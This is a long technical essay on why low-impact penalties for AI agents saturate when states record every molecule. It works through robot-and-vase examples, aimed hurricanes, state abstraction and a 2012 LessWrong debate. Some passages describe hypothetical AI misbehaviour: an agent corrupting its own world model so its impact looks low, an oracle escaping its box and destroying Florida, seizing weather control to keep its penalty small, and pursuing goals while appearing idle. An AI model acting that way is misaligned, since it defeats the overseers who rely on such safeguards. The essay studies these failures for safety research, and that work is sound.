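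After the robot walks through the air, the air has almost the same entropy as before, because both arrangements belong to nearly the same macrostate. Entropy is therefore a less direct explanation of why the air can't be put back in this case. The air's high entropy means that this macrostate contains a vast number of microstates. A piston or a cooler can return the air to the right macrostate, but chance determines which microstate it ends up in. To reach a particular microstate on purpose, the robot would have to measure and steer every molecule.

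If the robot can push the air back into its original half of the room in 50 steps, the macrostate has a reachability of about 0.6 at γ = 0.99, while the reachability of the exact microstate is practically zero.

### Where the heat goes

Compressing the air at constant temperature releases as much heat as the work put in, at least 3.5 million joules. If the robot vents this heat outdoors, the room returns to its earlier state, but the street is slightly warmer and a power station has burned some fuel. The robot has therefore restored the earlier state only if the definition of that state leaves out these changes outside the room.

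Textbooks describe an ideal "reversible" process that completes the task with no waste beyond this minimum. Its forces are so finely balanced that it could run equally well in either direction. Norton (2016), in *The Impossible Process*, argues that no such process exists, because nothing moves if the forces balance exactly, and the process is irreversible if they don't. On his account, "reversible process" is a name for a set of real, irreversible processes in which the imbalance can be as small as one likes but never zero.

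The machinery that carries out a process also dissipates energy. In the textbook example, a pile of sand holds down a piston, and the gas expands as the grains are removed one at a time. Norton (2017), in *Thermodynamically reversible processes in statistical physics*, objects that the calculation leaves out whatever removes the grains. This omission matters little for a large piston. At the scale of molecules, however, heat makes the machinery itself jitter, which can easily reverse a step that has just been completed. The device has to dissipate energy to prevent this.

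Norton calculates that for a step to be p times as likely to end up finished as to slip back to the start, it must create entropy of at least k · ln(1 + p). Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, which corresponds to an energy of 3kT, and odds of 72 billion to 1 require only 25k. Both energies are negligible next to the kilowatt-hour for the piston, but in a molecular-scale process even 3kT is comparable to all the energy involved.

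Suppose the robot could correct each molecule with a single step of this kind. At odds of 20 to 1, about 6 × 10²⁵ molecules would still be wrong. To reduce the expected number of failures to one, the robot would need odds of about 10²⁷ to 1, which take 62kT of energy per molecule. The whole room would take about 315 million joules, 90 times the minimum for the piston. A large electric car's battery holds about that much, so the energy requirement alone wouldn't stop the robot. But all of that energy would become heat, enough to raise the temperature of the room's air by thousands of degrees unless the robot sent it elsewhere.

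The robot would also need a record of the earlier state. Storing three numbers for a molecule's position and three for its velocity, each to 30 decimal places, takes about 600 bits, so the whole room would take 7.5 × 10²⁹ bits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must give off at least kT · ln 2 of heat, which is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasing the whole record would then release at least 2.1 billion joules, about as much energy as a full tank of petrol. Physicists and philosophers still dispute how generally Landauer's limit can be proved, but Norton's argument about machinery gives a separate reason to expect the process to dissipate energy.

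If the state includes everything, it includes the robot's own memory and battery, so restoring the earlier state means erasing the record of the walk and returning the battery to its original charge. Erasing the record warms the room, and recharging the battery uses fuel somewhere else. The designer can end this chain of side effects only by leaving part of the world out of the state. Software designers do this routinely. When a program restores a file from a saved copy, the state is the contents of the file and excludes the heat from the processor.

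### Reversal and recurrence

The laws of motion seem to allow the exact restoration that the robot can't achieve. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt pointed out that Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time. If something reversed the velocity of every molecule at the same instant, the molecules would retrace their collisions in reverse order, and air that had spread through a room would gather again in its original half. A second reversal would then give each molecule its original velocity as well as its original position. The gas still contains the information needed for this. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) notes that collisions create correlations between molecules, and the reversal would have to preserve all of them.

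Physicists can achieve something like this reversal in simpler systems. In the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950, the magnetic nuclei in a sample drift out of step with one another, and a radio pulse brings them back into step. This works because the nuclei hardly disturb one another and the pulse acts on all of them alike. In air, each molecule collides with others billions of times a second, and no known pulse reverses the molecules' velocities.

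Any reversal would also have to be accurate enough that its errors stay small through the collisions on the way back. For a gas of discs, *Collapses and Avoiding Wave Function Spreading* (2014) gives the condition that the initial error, multiplied by the growth factor once for each collision, must stay smaller than a disc. The paper calls this "classically impractical and quantum mechanically outright impossible". Fixing the positions so precisely would, by the uncertainty principle, require momenta and energies so large that the gas would collapse into a black hole.

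"Impossible" here means that the discs cannot be prepared so precisely. The laws of physics still allow a return, since the basic equation of quantum mechanics can also run backwards. Givental also argues that the real world has no guaranteed definite past, which would leave the robot without an exact earlier state to return to. His argument depends on the premise that differences below a certain size have no physical meaning, and he describes his own simulations as childish. The argument that the robot cannot restore the earlier state doesn't need this premise, because an error far too small to measure is enough to ruin the reversal.

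The reversal would also have to include the walls, the light that has left through the window, and the robot itself, so it is unclear what would carry it out. A robot whose particles were running backwards would not be following a plan to restore the room, because it would be walking backwards across the floor and losing its memories of the walk in reverse order.

Waiting for the earlier state to recur by itself would take far too long. Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890 shows that an isolated mechanical system with a fixed energy and a limited space to move in will, from almost any starting state, eventually return as close to that state as one likes. But even for all the air to gather in one half of the room by chance would take around 10^(3.8 × 10²⁶) seconds, and a close return of every molecule would take longer still. The robot would break down long before then, and the theorem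 doesn't apply to the room anyway, because the room isn't isolated.

An exact return is therefore infeasible, though not contradictory. Reachability depends on what the agent's best policy can achieve, and neither Loschmidt's reversal nor Poincaré's recurrence gives the robot a policy it could carry out. With γ at 0.99, the wait for a recurrence is so long that reachability is indistinguishable from zero. With γ at 1, waiting does not reduce reachability, so in a perfectly isolated room recurrence would make the earlier state reachable. The fragments of a broken vase would also eventually come together again, so the robot would receive no penalty for breaking it.

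## What the penalties do when every molecule counts

The exact earlier arrangement of the air has a reachability of practically zero, so every larger state that includes it does too. A penalty computed over such states still has a value, but that value no longer depends on how much damage the agent does.

### A vase and the air around it

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase. It gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, 9 for walking carefully around the vase, and 10 for walking straight through it. The state records whether the vase is intact and how all the air molecules are arranged.

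Each of the three choices puts the air into its own set of L arrangements. The robot can then bring about any arrangement in that set, which is a generous assumption, but none in the other two. The air has 3L possible arrangements in all, and the vase can be intact or broken, so there are 6L states. The robot can break the vase later but can't mend it. The baseline is doing nothing, and there is no discounting.

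If the robot does nothing, it can still reach 2L states, made up of L arrangements of the air with the vase intact and the same L with it broken. If it walks carefully, it can also reach 2L states, but none of the same ones, because the air is now in a different set of arrangements. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only L states. The table gives the resulting penalties before multiplication by β.

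| Choice | Reward | Baseline's states lost | New states gained | Relative reachability | With absolute differences | If the state records only the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 9 | 2L | 2L | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 10 | 2L | L | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Relative reachability gives both walks a penalty of 2L/6L, or 1/3. The careful walk therefore scores 9 − β/3 and the walk that breaks the vase scores 10 − β/3, so the robot never chooses the careful walk, whatever β is. It breaks the vase when β is below 30 and does nothing when β is above 30.

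If the state records only whether the vase is broken, there are two states. Walking carefully leaves both reachable and breaking the vase makes one unreachable, so the penalties are 0 and 1/2. The robot then walks carefully for any β above 2. Only the state representation has changed, not the formula or the rewards.

The number of arrangements cancels out of the result, so the trouble doesn't come from there being so many molecules. It would arise even if L were 1. What matters is that the robot's choice and the baseline lead to futures with no state in common. In that case R(current; s) is 0 for every state s that the robot could have reached from the baseline, and relative reachability reduces to

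d = (1/|S|) · Σ R(baseline; s)

The current state no longer appears in the formula, so the robot would receive the same penalty if it set fire to the room. The penalty is saturated, as in Sushi, where the belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did.

Counting gains as well as losses makes the problem worse. With absolute differences, the saturated penalty is the sum above plus a second sum for everything the robot can still reach from its current state. An action that destroys options shrinks the second sum, so it carries a smaller penalty than a harmless one. In the table, the penalty is 2/3 for walking carefully and 1/2 for breaking the vase. The robot breaks the vase when β is below 20 and does nothing when β is above 20. With ten vases, the penalty for walking carefully would still be 2/3, while the penalty for breaking all ten would be just over 1/3.

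The penalty could work if the robot had some control over the air, but it would need a surprising amount. Let p be the robot's probability of moving the air from its present set into any chosen arrangement in another set. For real air, p is indistinguishable from zero. The relative reachability penalty, before multiplying by β, is (1 − p)/3 for the careful walk and (2 + p)/6 for the careless one. At p = 1/2, the robot walks carefully for any β between 4 and 54. When p is below about 7%, no β makes it walk carefully. At 1%, β would have to exceed 200 for the careful walk to beat the careless one, but the robot stops walking altogether at a β of about 30.

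The stepwise inaction baseline doesn't help either. It adds a new penalty at every step, so if every step except a pause gets the maximum penalty, the agent is in effect penalized for moving. Suppose going around the vase takes seven steps and going through it takes five. With the unreachability penalty, the detour is penalized 7β and the shortcut 5β, so raising β makes the shortcut more attractive.

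Relative reachability gives the robot a further reason to break the vase. The saturated penalty at each step is the share of all states that the robot could have reached if it had paused instead. Breaking the vase halves that share, and so halves the penalty at every later step.

### When the world model improves

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, split the problem of defining low impact into three parts: choosing a baseline, measuring the difference from it, and building a world model that the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. The robot's baseline was fixed from the start, so its failure comes from the measure and the model.

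Armstrong and Levinstein say the fundamental problem is that every action has a large impact at the level of atoms. A measure that comes in degrees, such as how far matter has moved, still barely distinguishes a robot's careful walk through a room from one that knocks down a vase. The air in a room of 50 cubic metres weighs about 60 kilograms. Once draughts have mixed it thoroughly, a typical molecule is some 2.8 metres from where it would have been if the robot had stayed still. Multiplying mass by distance gives about 168 kilogram-metres for the careful walk. If a one-kilogram vase also falls one metre, the total rises to 169.

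This measure does give the broken vase a higher penalty, but the difference is too small to be useful. The extra kilogram-metre outweighs the extra unit of reward only when β is above 1, and the careful walk then has a penalty of more than 168 for a reward of 9. The robot already stops walking at a β of about 0.06.

Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's that works the same way on a larger scale. An agent calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Compared with moving that much mass, killing every human would count as a trivial impact.

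The third problem is harder to notice, because the agent's world model can change while everything the designer wrote stays the same. When β is 10 and the robot's model contains only the vase, the careful walk is worth 9 and the careless one 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot goes around the vase and passes every test. Later it learns about air, and the penalty is then computed over the finer states. The careful walk is now worth about 5.7 and the careless one about 6.7, so the robot walks through the vase.

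With β at 10, the robot keeps fetching and carrying after the discovery, so people can tell that the safeguard has failed only by noticing the damage. The same discovery would have made the robot stop working if β had been 40, and somebody would soon have investigated.

A system that learns could undergo this change during ordinary training. Early on, its model links a few actions to a few results, and most of its actions seem to leave most of the world unaffected. A more capable system learns that switching a single transistor disturbs, however slightly, everything its influence can ever reach. All its actions then carry the maximum penalty, so it behaves as though there were no penalty. This may happen only once the system is too capable for its operators to shut down, in which case their earlier tests were little guide to how it would behave.

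People's judgments of impact can similarly change when their picture of the world does. Naiff and Goel mention a believer who loses their faith and no longer regards private blasphemy as a grave act. They want a definition of low impact that still matches human intuition after the agent's model has improved, but they found little work on how to get one. They also note that an agent which measures impact with its own model has an incentive to corrupt that model so that its impact appears low. They think this incentive is stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because believing its impact is low also helps the agent achieve things in the world.

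### Hurricanes on purpose

A saturated penalty fails to deter deliberate disasters as well as broken vases. Suppose that whatever a powerful agent does will change which storms form next year. If those changes already bring the penalty to its maximum, deliberately choosing the storms doesn't increase it. Walking to the door and arranging for a hurricane to strike a particular city then have the same penalty, so the agent will prefer the hurricane if it brings even slightly more reward.

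Meteorologists have tried a version of this in a computer model. They made small changes to the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and the simulated storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the East Coast of the United States in 2012. Changes to the atmosphere around the hurricane mattered more than changes to the hurricane itself. The model was too coarse to resolve the storm's core, and calculating such changes is far easier than making them in the real atmosphere. But the experiment suggests that a small, well-chosen disturbance can be enough to steer a storm.

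In February 2019, Daniel Filan, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published a collection of test cases for impact measures (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures*, 2019). In one of them, Chaotic Hurricanes, the agent can't avoid redirecting some hurricanes by accident, so a usable measure has to allow that and still penalise the agent for aiming one. An accidentally redirected hurricane and an aimed one may be physically alike, so the measure has to distinguish them by whether the agent chose its action because of the storm. To find that out, somebody would have to read the agent's aims from its internal workings. Nobody yet has a satisfactory account of what it means for a system to be optimising for one thing in the world and not another.

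An agent may also try to control the weather to keep its own impact low. With β at 12, the robot in the earlier room example incurs a penalty of 4 for each errand. Suppose it could build machinery that holds the air to a fixed course, so that its later errands disturb nothing. Ten errands would incur a total penalty of 40 without the machinery, but only 4 with it, all from the construction. The robot's total penalty would be lower with the machinery from the second errand onward. Controlling the weather should incur an enormous penalty, but because the penalty saturates, it is no larger than the one for crossing the room.

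### The same problem with people

Merging the states that differ only in their molecules solves this problem for the room in the example, at least as long as nothing leaves the room. It fails over longer periods because small disturbances grow.

Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, compares the name of the next US president with something that seems far less important, the species of a plant in his back garden. The plant interacts with the particles around it, and within eight minutes, the time light takes to reach the sun, the sun's atoms are in different positions than they would have been with another plant. Armstrong adds that merely thinking of the wrong name for the plant would also have changed the atoms' positions.

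People don't care about atoms in the sun, but the same chain of causes also affects things they do care about. In Naiff and Goel's example, somebody lifts a finger, the disturbance eventually alters the weather, and the weather delays a couple by a few seconds, so a different sperm fertilises the egg and a different person is born. That person changes other people's lives, and after a few generations the population consists of different individuals.

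The vase calculation gives the same result if we replace the L arrangements of air with L possible populations a century from now. Each of the robot's choices, including doing nothing, leads to populations that the other choices can't lead to, so both walks again carry a penalty of 1/3. The penalty would stay saturated even if a designer merged all states that contain the same people in the same places with the same possessions, a far coarser description than anything in physics.

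To go further, the designer would have to treat states in which different people exist as equivalent. This would be an odd choice, because an agent that killed one person and arranged for the birth of another would then count as having changed nothing.

People don't run into this difficulty when they judge their own actions. A driver who takes a different route to work may well change who is born, and everyone would agree that the two outcomes differ. But nobody holds the driver responsible, because nobody can predict who would be born after each route. It seems natural to excuse the agent for the same reason.

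### An argument from 2012

Armstrong's LessWrong post contains an early version of that thought, and the comments contain an early objection to it. He imagines an AI, the master, that writes the program for a second AI, the disciple. A random event then either lets the program through or, with a small probability, erases it. The master receives a limited reward for getting some paperclips made and is penalized for any difference between the futures it expects with and without the disciple.

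Comparing fully detailed futures is useless here, for the same reason as in the room. Any detailed future either contains a working disciple or doesn't, so it is almost impossible in one of the two cases. The difference is therefore at its maximum whatever the disciple does. To avoid this, Armstrong groups similar worlds and compares the probability of each group.

He also warns that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of a hundred equally likely towns, and running the disciple will change which one. If the master estimates each town's risk with the disciple and then without, it gets 1% both times, so the difference is zero. If it estimates the difference directly, the hurricane is certain to hit a different town in the two cases, so the disciple seems to have an enormous impact. Only the first order excludes the butterfly effect. The formula that Naiff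 and Goel offer as an illustration takes the expected value of the difference itself, so it would count the change of town as an impact.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto the course it would otherwise have taken. It seemed obvious to him that a huge penalty over the whole world would produce an AI that uses a great deal of power.

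Armstrong conceded that this could happen if none of the groupings picked up the nanotechnology and the penalty averaged over many quantities. He proposed including many chaotic quantities and penalising the largest deviation in any of them at any moment. If the AI could predict its effect on even one, it would expect a large penalty and do nothing. But the world a hundred million years from now will look very different even if all goes well, so a penalty set by the largest deviation at any time would again saturate, staying close to its maximum for every action.

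Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied more simply that the AI can always do nothing, so if its reward lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1. The designer then only needs a penalty that exceeds 1 for nanotechnology and stays below the reward for some useful action. Yudkowsky answered that no such penalty could avoid the butterfly effect, because even a different pattern of firing transistors has effects that keep growing outside a sealed box.

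Christiano agreed about the effects but not about the penalty, because the penalty is defined by what the AI believes. He suggested imagining that a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million small events happen, so that reversing any one event would make or prevent it. But if the AI is only 99% sure about each of the other events, reversing one changes its estimate of the hurricane's probability by about 0.98 to the power of a million, or one part in 10⁸⁷⁷⁴. The AI would therefore expect the transistors to have practically no effect on the weather.

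A commenter called wedrifid objected that the actual world is in one exact state, so the sneeze either leads to a hurricane or doesn't, and the 50% reflects only somebody's ignorance. This objection fails against Christiano's penalty, which was meant to use that ignorance. But wedrifid then described an effect that the AI could foresee.

An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, has to say whether a certain computer program ever halts. The program does halt, which happens to prove a theorem that leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The oracle works all this out before it answers. Saying yes will transform the world, and refusing to answer may be worse, since the researchers would learn from the refusal how significant the question was. The oracle therefore has to do something drastic to keep its impact low.

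Yudkowsky thought one predictable case like this was enough to reject the proposal. He would have used the example of an answer that leads a researcher to break up with their partner, after which the oracle does everything it can to reunite them. He had already described an oracle whose answer causes a sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

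Christiano fell back on a narrower scheme. The penalty would cover only the world outside the box, and only for the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except a small store holding the answer, which they would read after the hour ended. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure still contributed to safety, or whether the safety came from the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer. Christiano replied that the scheme was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, and he doubted that Armstrong's more general aim was possible. He also thought that the AI might choose its answer maliciously, which the scheme does not prevent.

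Christiano seems to be right about effects that the AI can't predict, and Yudkowsky about those it can. But each improvement in the AI's forecasts moves some effects from the first group to the second, turning harmless noise into foreseen impact. An AI that could predict everything would again be working with the fully detailed futures that Armstrong rejected at the start.

### Leaving butterfly effects out

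Naiff and Goel nonetheless conclude that any measure of low impact should count only effects that the agent can to some degree predict. Such a measure could still penalize an agent for releasing poison, even if the agent didn't know who would be hurt. If the poison will kill one person in a town of a thousand, the agent can foresee that everyone's risk of death has gone up by a tenth of a percentage point, which adds up to one expected death across the town. The displaced hurricane, by contrast, leaves every town's risk unchanged. A penalty that adds up changes in risk can therefore count the poison and not the hurricane, though one based only on the largest change in any single person's risk would be very small for the poison.

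A more serious objection is that an agent could cause harm through effects the penalty leaves out. How strong this objection is depends on whose predictions the penalty uses. Suppose the agent has worked out that starting a fan at 9.01 instead of 9.00 will send next month's hurricane to a town whose destruction would benefit the agent.

A penalty that uses the agent's own predictions closes the loophole. It includes this hurricane, because the agent can't deliberately cause what it can't foresee. But an agent able to make this forecast can make others like it, and it will foresee that walking to the window also moves the hurricane from one town to another. Because the penalty counts that too, it becomes large for everything except doing nothing, and the agent again either stops working or looks for a way to control the weather.

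The penalty could instead use a *weak world model*, one too crude to predict butterfly effects. Such a model gives every town a 1% risk whether the fan starts at 9.00 or 9.01, so the penalty for the fan is zero. The agent can then walk to the window without being penalized for its effect on the weather, but it can also send the hurricane to any town it chooses without being penalized. The penalty misses any harm that the agent can predict and the weak model can't, and there is more such harm as the agent gets better at forecasting.

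Limiting the agent itself to the weak model would close the gap. The agent couldn't aim a hurricane because it couldn't predict how its actions would affect one. People are in roughly the same position. This may be the easiest solution, but it would make the system less useful. People want capable systems largely for their foresight, and a system that can't foresee remote consequences can't warn anyone about them. It could also accidentally do serious damage that its model doesn't cover.

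There is a smaller loophole of the same kind in what counts as doing nothing. Yudkowsky noted in the 2012 discussion that if the coarse description counts many slightly different behaviours as doing nothing, the agent can choose freely among them. It might vary the timing of its display or the radio noise from its circuits. A crude observer would record the machine as idle, but an agent that could trace the consequences of each variation could be pursuing its other goals the whole time.

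The remaining proposal is to preserve options rather than require exact states. No state ever recurs in a chaotic world, but an option can remain available in every branch. The vase is intact in half of the 6L states, including some in each of the three sets of air. The robot can still reach such a state after a careful walk, but not after a careless one. A penalty averaged over two goals, having an intact vase and having a broken one, is 0 for the careful walk and 1/2 for the careless one. The vase-only representation gave the same figures, but here the state still includes the air.

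This does answer the problem of irreversible air if the goals are of the right kind. Suppose instead that each goal is a random collection of states, formed by tossing a coin for each of the 6L states. The robot attains a goal if it can reach any state in the collection. Even after breaking the vase it can reach L states, and the chance that a given collection includes none of them is 1 in 2^L. With only a hundred arrangements of air per set, that is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Almost every random goal stays attainable whatever the robot does, so the penalty is practically zero for both walks, whereas it was 1/3 for both when the goals were single states. In either case the robot breaks the vase unless β is high enough to stop it from walking at all (with single states) or astronomically large (with random collections).

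A penalty based on the agent's options also leaves room for harm, because it measures what the agent can still do, not what has happened to anyone else. Naiff and Goel observe that a sufficiently powerful agent can have a great impact and still keep its goals attainable, because it has so many ways of attaining them. A robot that can order a new vase loses no option by breaking the old one. A hurricane that destroys a distant city doesn't affect the robot's ability to keep the vase in its own room intact.

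## Coarser states and approximate return

Penalties built on options need somebody to pick the right options. A designer can instead loosen what counts as returning to an earlier state. The designer can merge fine states into a single coarser state when they differ only in their air, or keep the fine states and give the agent partial credit for getting close to the earlier one. Either change makes return possible again, but can also make permanent damage look reversible.

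### Merging states

A merging map φ assigns every fine state x to a coarse state φ(x). Under the usual rule, coarse state X leads to coarse state Y if at least one fine state in X leads to at least one fine state in Y. A program can then compute reachability from these coarse steps, using the same formula as before.

The penalty saturates if the map is so fine that it records the air, as in the vase example, but a map that is too coarse hides real losses. Suppose the designer of the Box gridworld records the agent's position but not the box's. Just after pushing the box into the corner, the agent is one step from its starting square, and taking that step restores the starting coarse state. With γ at 0.99, the unreachability penalty is therefore only 0.01, even though the box can never be moved again.

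Recording the box and leaving out the agent seems safer, and it separates the good push from the bad one in Box, but it fails in a narrow corridor.

### Paths that exist only between coarse states

A box is on square 3 of a corridor five squares long and one wide. The agent, standing to its left, pushes it to square 4. The agent can't push it back, because it would have to reach square 5 and the box is in the way. But the box is also on square 4 in another fine state, where the agent stands on square 5 and can push the box back to 3. If the map records only the box's position, both fine states become "box on 4". That coarse state leads to "box on 3", so the coarse reachability of the earlier state is 0.99, although its real reachability is 0.

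Zilles and Holte (2010), in *The computational complexity of avoiding spurious states in state space abstraction*, call a coarse state *spurious* if coarse steps lead to it from φ(s) but no sequence of real steps leads from s to any fine state in it. In their smallest example, which has four states, s1 leads to s2 and s3 leads to s4, with no connection between the two pairs. Merging s2 with s3 creates a path from s1 to s4.

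They were writing about planning programs, which often search a coarse version of a problem to estimate how far away the goal is in the full version. Spurious states create shortcuts that make these estimates too low. In an impact penalty, the same shortcuts would make lost states look reachable.

In a deterministic world, every real path becomes a coarse path with at most as many steps, so coarse reachability can be too high but never too low. An unreachability penalty computed from it can therefore miss damage but can't overstate it. Relative reachability subtracts one such estimate from another, so its errors can go in either direction.

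Zilles, Ball and Holte, in *Downward Path Preserving State Space Abstractions*, show how many spurious states an ordinary map can produce. They used Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, with seven blocks and four places on the table. This version has 604,800 arrangements, all reachable from one another. Their map left out what was on top of blocks 1 to 4, which reduced the arrangements to 89,400 coarse states. But a program that followed the coarse steps back from the goal found 1,310,720 coarse states, more than twice the number of original arrangements.

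The extra states appeared because the map had removed conditions from the moves. Block 4 can move from block 5 to block 3 only if nothing is on top of block 4 or block 3. The map didn't record what was on top of either, so the coarse version of the move required only that block 4 be on block 5. The program could therefore pull block 4 out from under three other blocks. The resulting coarse state was impossible, because blocks 1 to 4 would have had to float in the air.

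A standard automatic check removed all but 1,541 of the spurious states. This saved a lot of memory but left the estimated distance to the goal unchanged, at an average of 7.10 moves, because the shortcuts ran through the few spurious states that were hardest to find. Hand-written rules removed 941 of the remaining states and raised the average to 7.16, and removing the last 600 raised it to 7.21.

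In Blocks World, the leftover shortcuts only slowed the search. The program examined about a quarter more positions with the automatic check than with no spurious states. Every arrangement there can be undone, so a shortcut can only make a real route look shorter. Where some actions are irreversible, as in the corridor, a single shortcut can make a return look easy when it is impossible.

### What a map has to keep

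A map has no spurious states if it is *downward path preserving*, meaning that for every fine state s, the coarse states reachable from φ(s) are exactly the coarse versions of the fine states reachable from s.

Checking this directly requires knowing what is reachable in the full world, which the map was supposed to make unnecessary. Zilles and Holte prove that the check is PSPACE-complete when a few compact rules describe the world, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. The check becomes manageable if somebody can list every state and every step, which is realistic for a gridworld but not for a room.

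They also give a simpler test, which is stricter than necessary. A map passes if it keeps every fact that determines whether an action is possible, and an action's effect on the kept facts depends only on kept facts. On a Rubik's Cube, every turn moves corner pieces to corner positions and edge pieces to edge positions, so a map can ignore all the corners or all the edges, but ignoring only some of the corners is risky. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a map can ignore the numbers on some tiles but has to keep the position of the gap, because the gap determines which tiles can move. The corridor map failed because it left out the agent's position, which determines which way the box can go.

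A map that passes this test also gets the number of steps right, because each coarse step matches a real step from every fine state in the group. Path-preserving maps don't guarantee this in general. For example, a coarse description of the Towers of Hanoi with two discs and three pegs might record only the position of the larger disc. That disc can always reach any peg, so there are no spurious states. But when the smaller disc is on top of it, moving the larger disc takes two steps and the coarse description shows one, so the discounted reachability is 0.99 when it should be 0.98.

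A map of the room can leave out the air and, for practical purposes, pass the test, because the robot can walk, lift and push however the molecules are arranged. Unfortunately, it can also leave out the vase if the vase doesn't affect how the robot moves. A map that merges every state into one fails the test because it keeps no facts, but it is still path-preserving because its only coarse state can't be spurious. Under that map, the penalty is zero whatever the robot does. Zilles and Holte have to exclude such trivial maps when they ask whether a world has a path-preserving one. Their condition makes a map accurate about what it records, but it doesn't determine what the map should record.

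### What the sensors can detect

An agent's sensors already merge states that they can't distinguish. In 2019 Krakovna pointed out that if an agent can't see air molecules, rooms that differ only in their molecules will look the same to it, as they do to people. But she also warned that poisonous gas matters to people and can be hard to perceive, so designers may not want to limit an agent to human senses.

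If the robot has only a camera, a room full of carbon monoxide and a room full of clean air count as the same state, so the robot gets no penalty for releasing the gas. A gas detector would fix this, but the designers would have to think of installing it, along with a detector for every other invisible hazard.

Defining states by sensor readings can also create paths that don't exist. A closed door looks the same to a camera whether or not it is locked. Since an unlocked door can be opened, the coarse state "door closed" leads to "door open", and a robot that has locked itself out of a room appears able to go back in.

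Limited sensors don't remove all the irrelevant detail either. Electronic noise makes two successive photographs of an untouched room differ in many pixels. If each exact photograph were a state, the agent would have almost as little chance of restoring one as of returning the air to its exact earlier state, and the designer would still have to decide which photographs to count as the same state.

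### A very long list of measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by a huge number of measurements, with continuous quantities sorted into bins, and treat two worlds as equivalent if all the measurements agree. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the South Pole at night, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The measurements must be numerous and varied enough that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein think this would take millions or even billions of measurements. People don't need to care about any of the things measured.

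The list has to leave out anything tied too closely to whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption. It could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to notice. The definitions can be crude. For example, the stock exchange figures could be defined as whatever signal arrives on a particular wire, even if the exchange no longer exists.

The penalty compares the probability of each combination of measurements with the AI turned on and with it off:

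R = max over worlds w of | P(V_w | on) − P(V_w | off) |

V_w is the list of values that the measurements take in world w. The formula doesn't involve the agent's ability to return to anything. A reachability penalty that used the same groups of worlds as states would fail because the list is so long. Suppose the agent could return each measurement to its old bin with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. Its chance of restoring them all would be 37% for a thousand measurements and about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ for a million.

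Comparing probabilities has a different weakness. Suppose there are a hundred independent measurements, each with ten equally likely values, so that every combination has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI shifts every measurement to values that could never have occurred without it, no combination's probability changes by more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the penalty is practically zero even though every measurement has changed. Adding up the changes over all combinations doesn't help much, because the total would reach its maximum even if only one measurement had shifted this way.

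The formula does respond to an AI that forces the measurements to particular values, because one combination then becomes almost certain. But Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could set the measurements to any values, including the expected ones. They intend the penalty to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful.

### Merging what the task doesn't need

Reinforcement learning has its own theory of merging states, called state abstraction, because an agent with fewer states to consider learns faster. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the existing definitions into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of abstraction.

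The strictest of these, *bisimulation*, allows two states to merge if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each coarse state. A looser definition merges states if each action has the same long-term value in all of them under the best policy. The loosest requires only that the same action be best in each state.

All of these definitions depend on the reward function, so they ignore differences between states that don't affect the task reward. Side effects are usually differences of this kind, which makes the definitions unsuitable for finding them. Suppose the robot earns reward only for carrying the box, and the vase doesn't affect that job. The room with an intact vase and the room with a broken one then offer the same rewards for the same actions, so bisimulation merges them. An impact penalty computed over the merged states is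 therefore zero for breaking the vase.

Dropping the condition about rewards makes matters worse, because the condition about probabilities alone never requires any two states to be kept separate. All states can then merge into one unless the designer supplies at least one distinction.

If the designer requires intact and broken vases to stay separate, bisimulation preserves every detail that affects the vase's chance of breaking. Two states merge only if their probabilities are exactly equal. One arrangement of air molecules might lead to a slightly stronger draught next month and raise the vase's chance of falling by one part in a billion, so most of the molecular detail remains.

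Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that merging only identical states doesn't help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. They instead merge nearly identical states and give guarantees about how well the agent will perform. These guarantees measure performance by the task reward, so they don't cover side effects that the reward ignores, such as a broken vase.

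Nearly identical states are also hard to sort into groups. If box positions within a centimetre of each other merge, then 0 merges with 1, 1 merges with 2, and eventually every position in the room is the same state. Fixed bins prevent this, but they can separate positions that are close together. With bins ten centimetres wide, moving the box from 9.9 to 10.1 centimetres changes the state, while moving it from 0.1 to 9.9 doesn't.

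### Credit for coming close

A graded measure avoids the sharp edges. Krakovna and colleagues define *similarity-based reachability* for large state spaces, where an agent might be unable to reach a given state but able to reach similar ones:

R(x; y) = max over policies of Σ (1 − γ) · γ^t · E[exp(−δ(s_t, y))]

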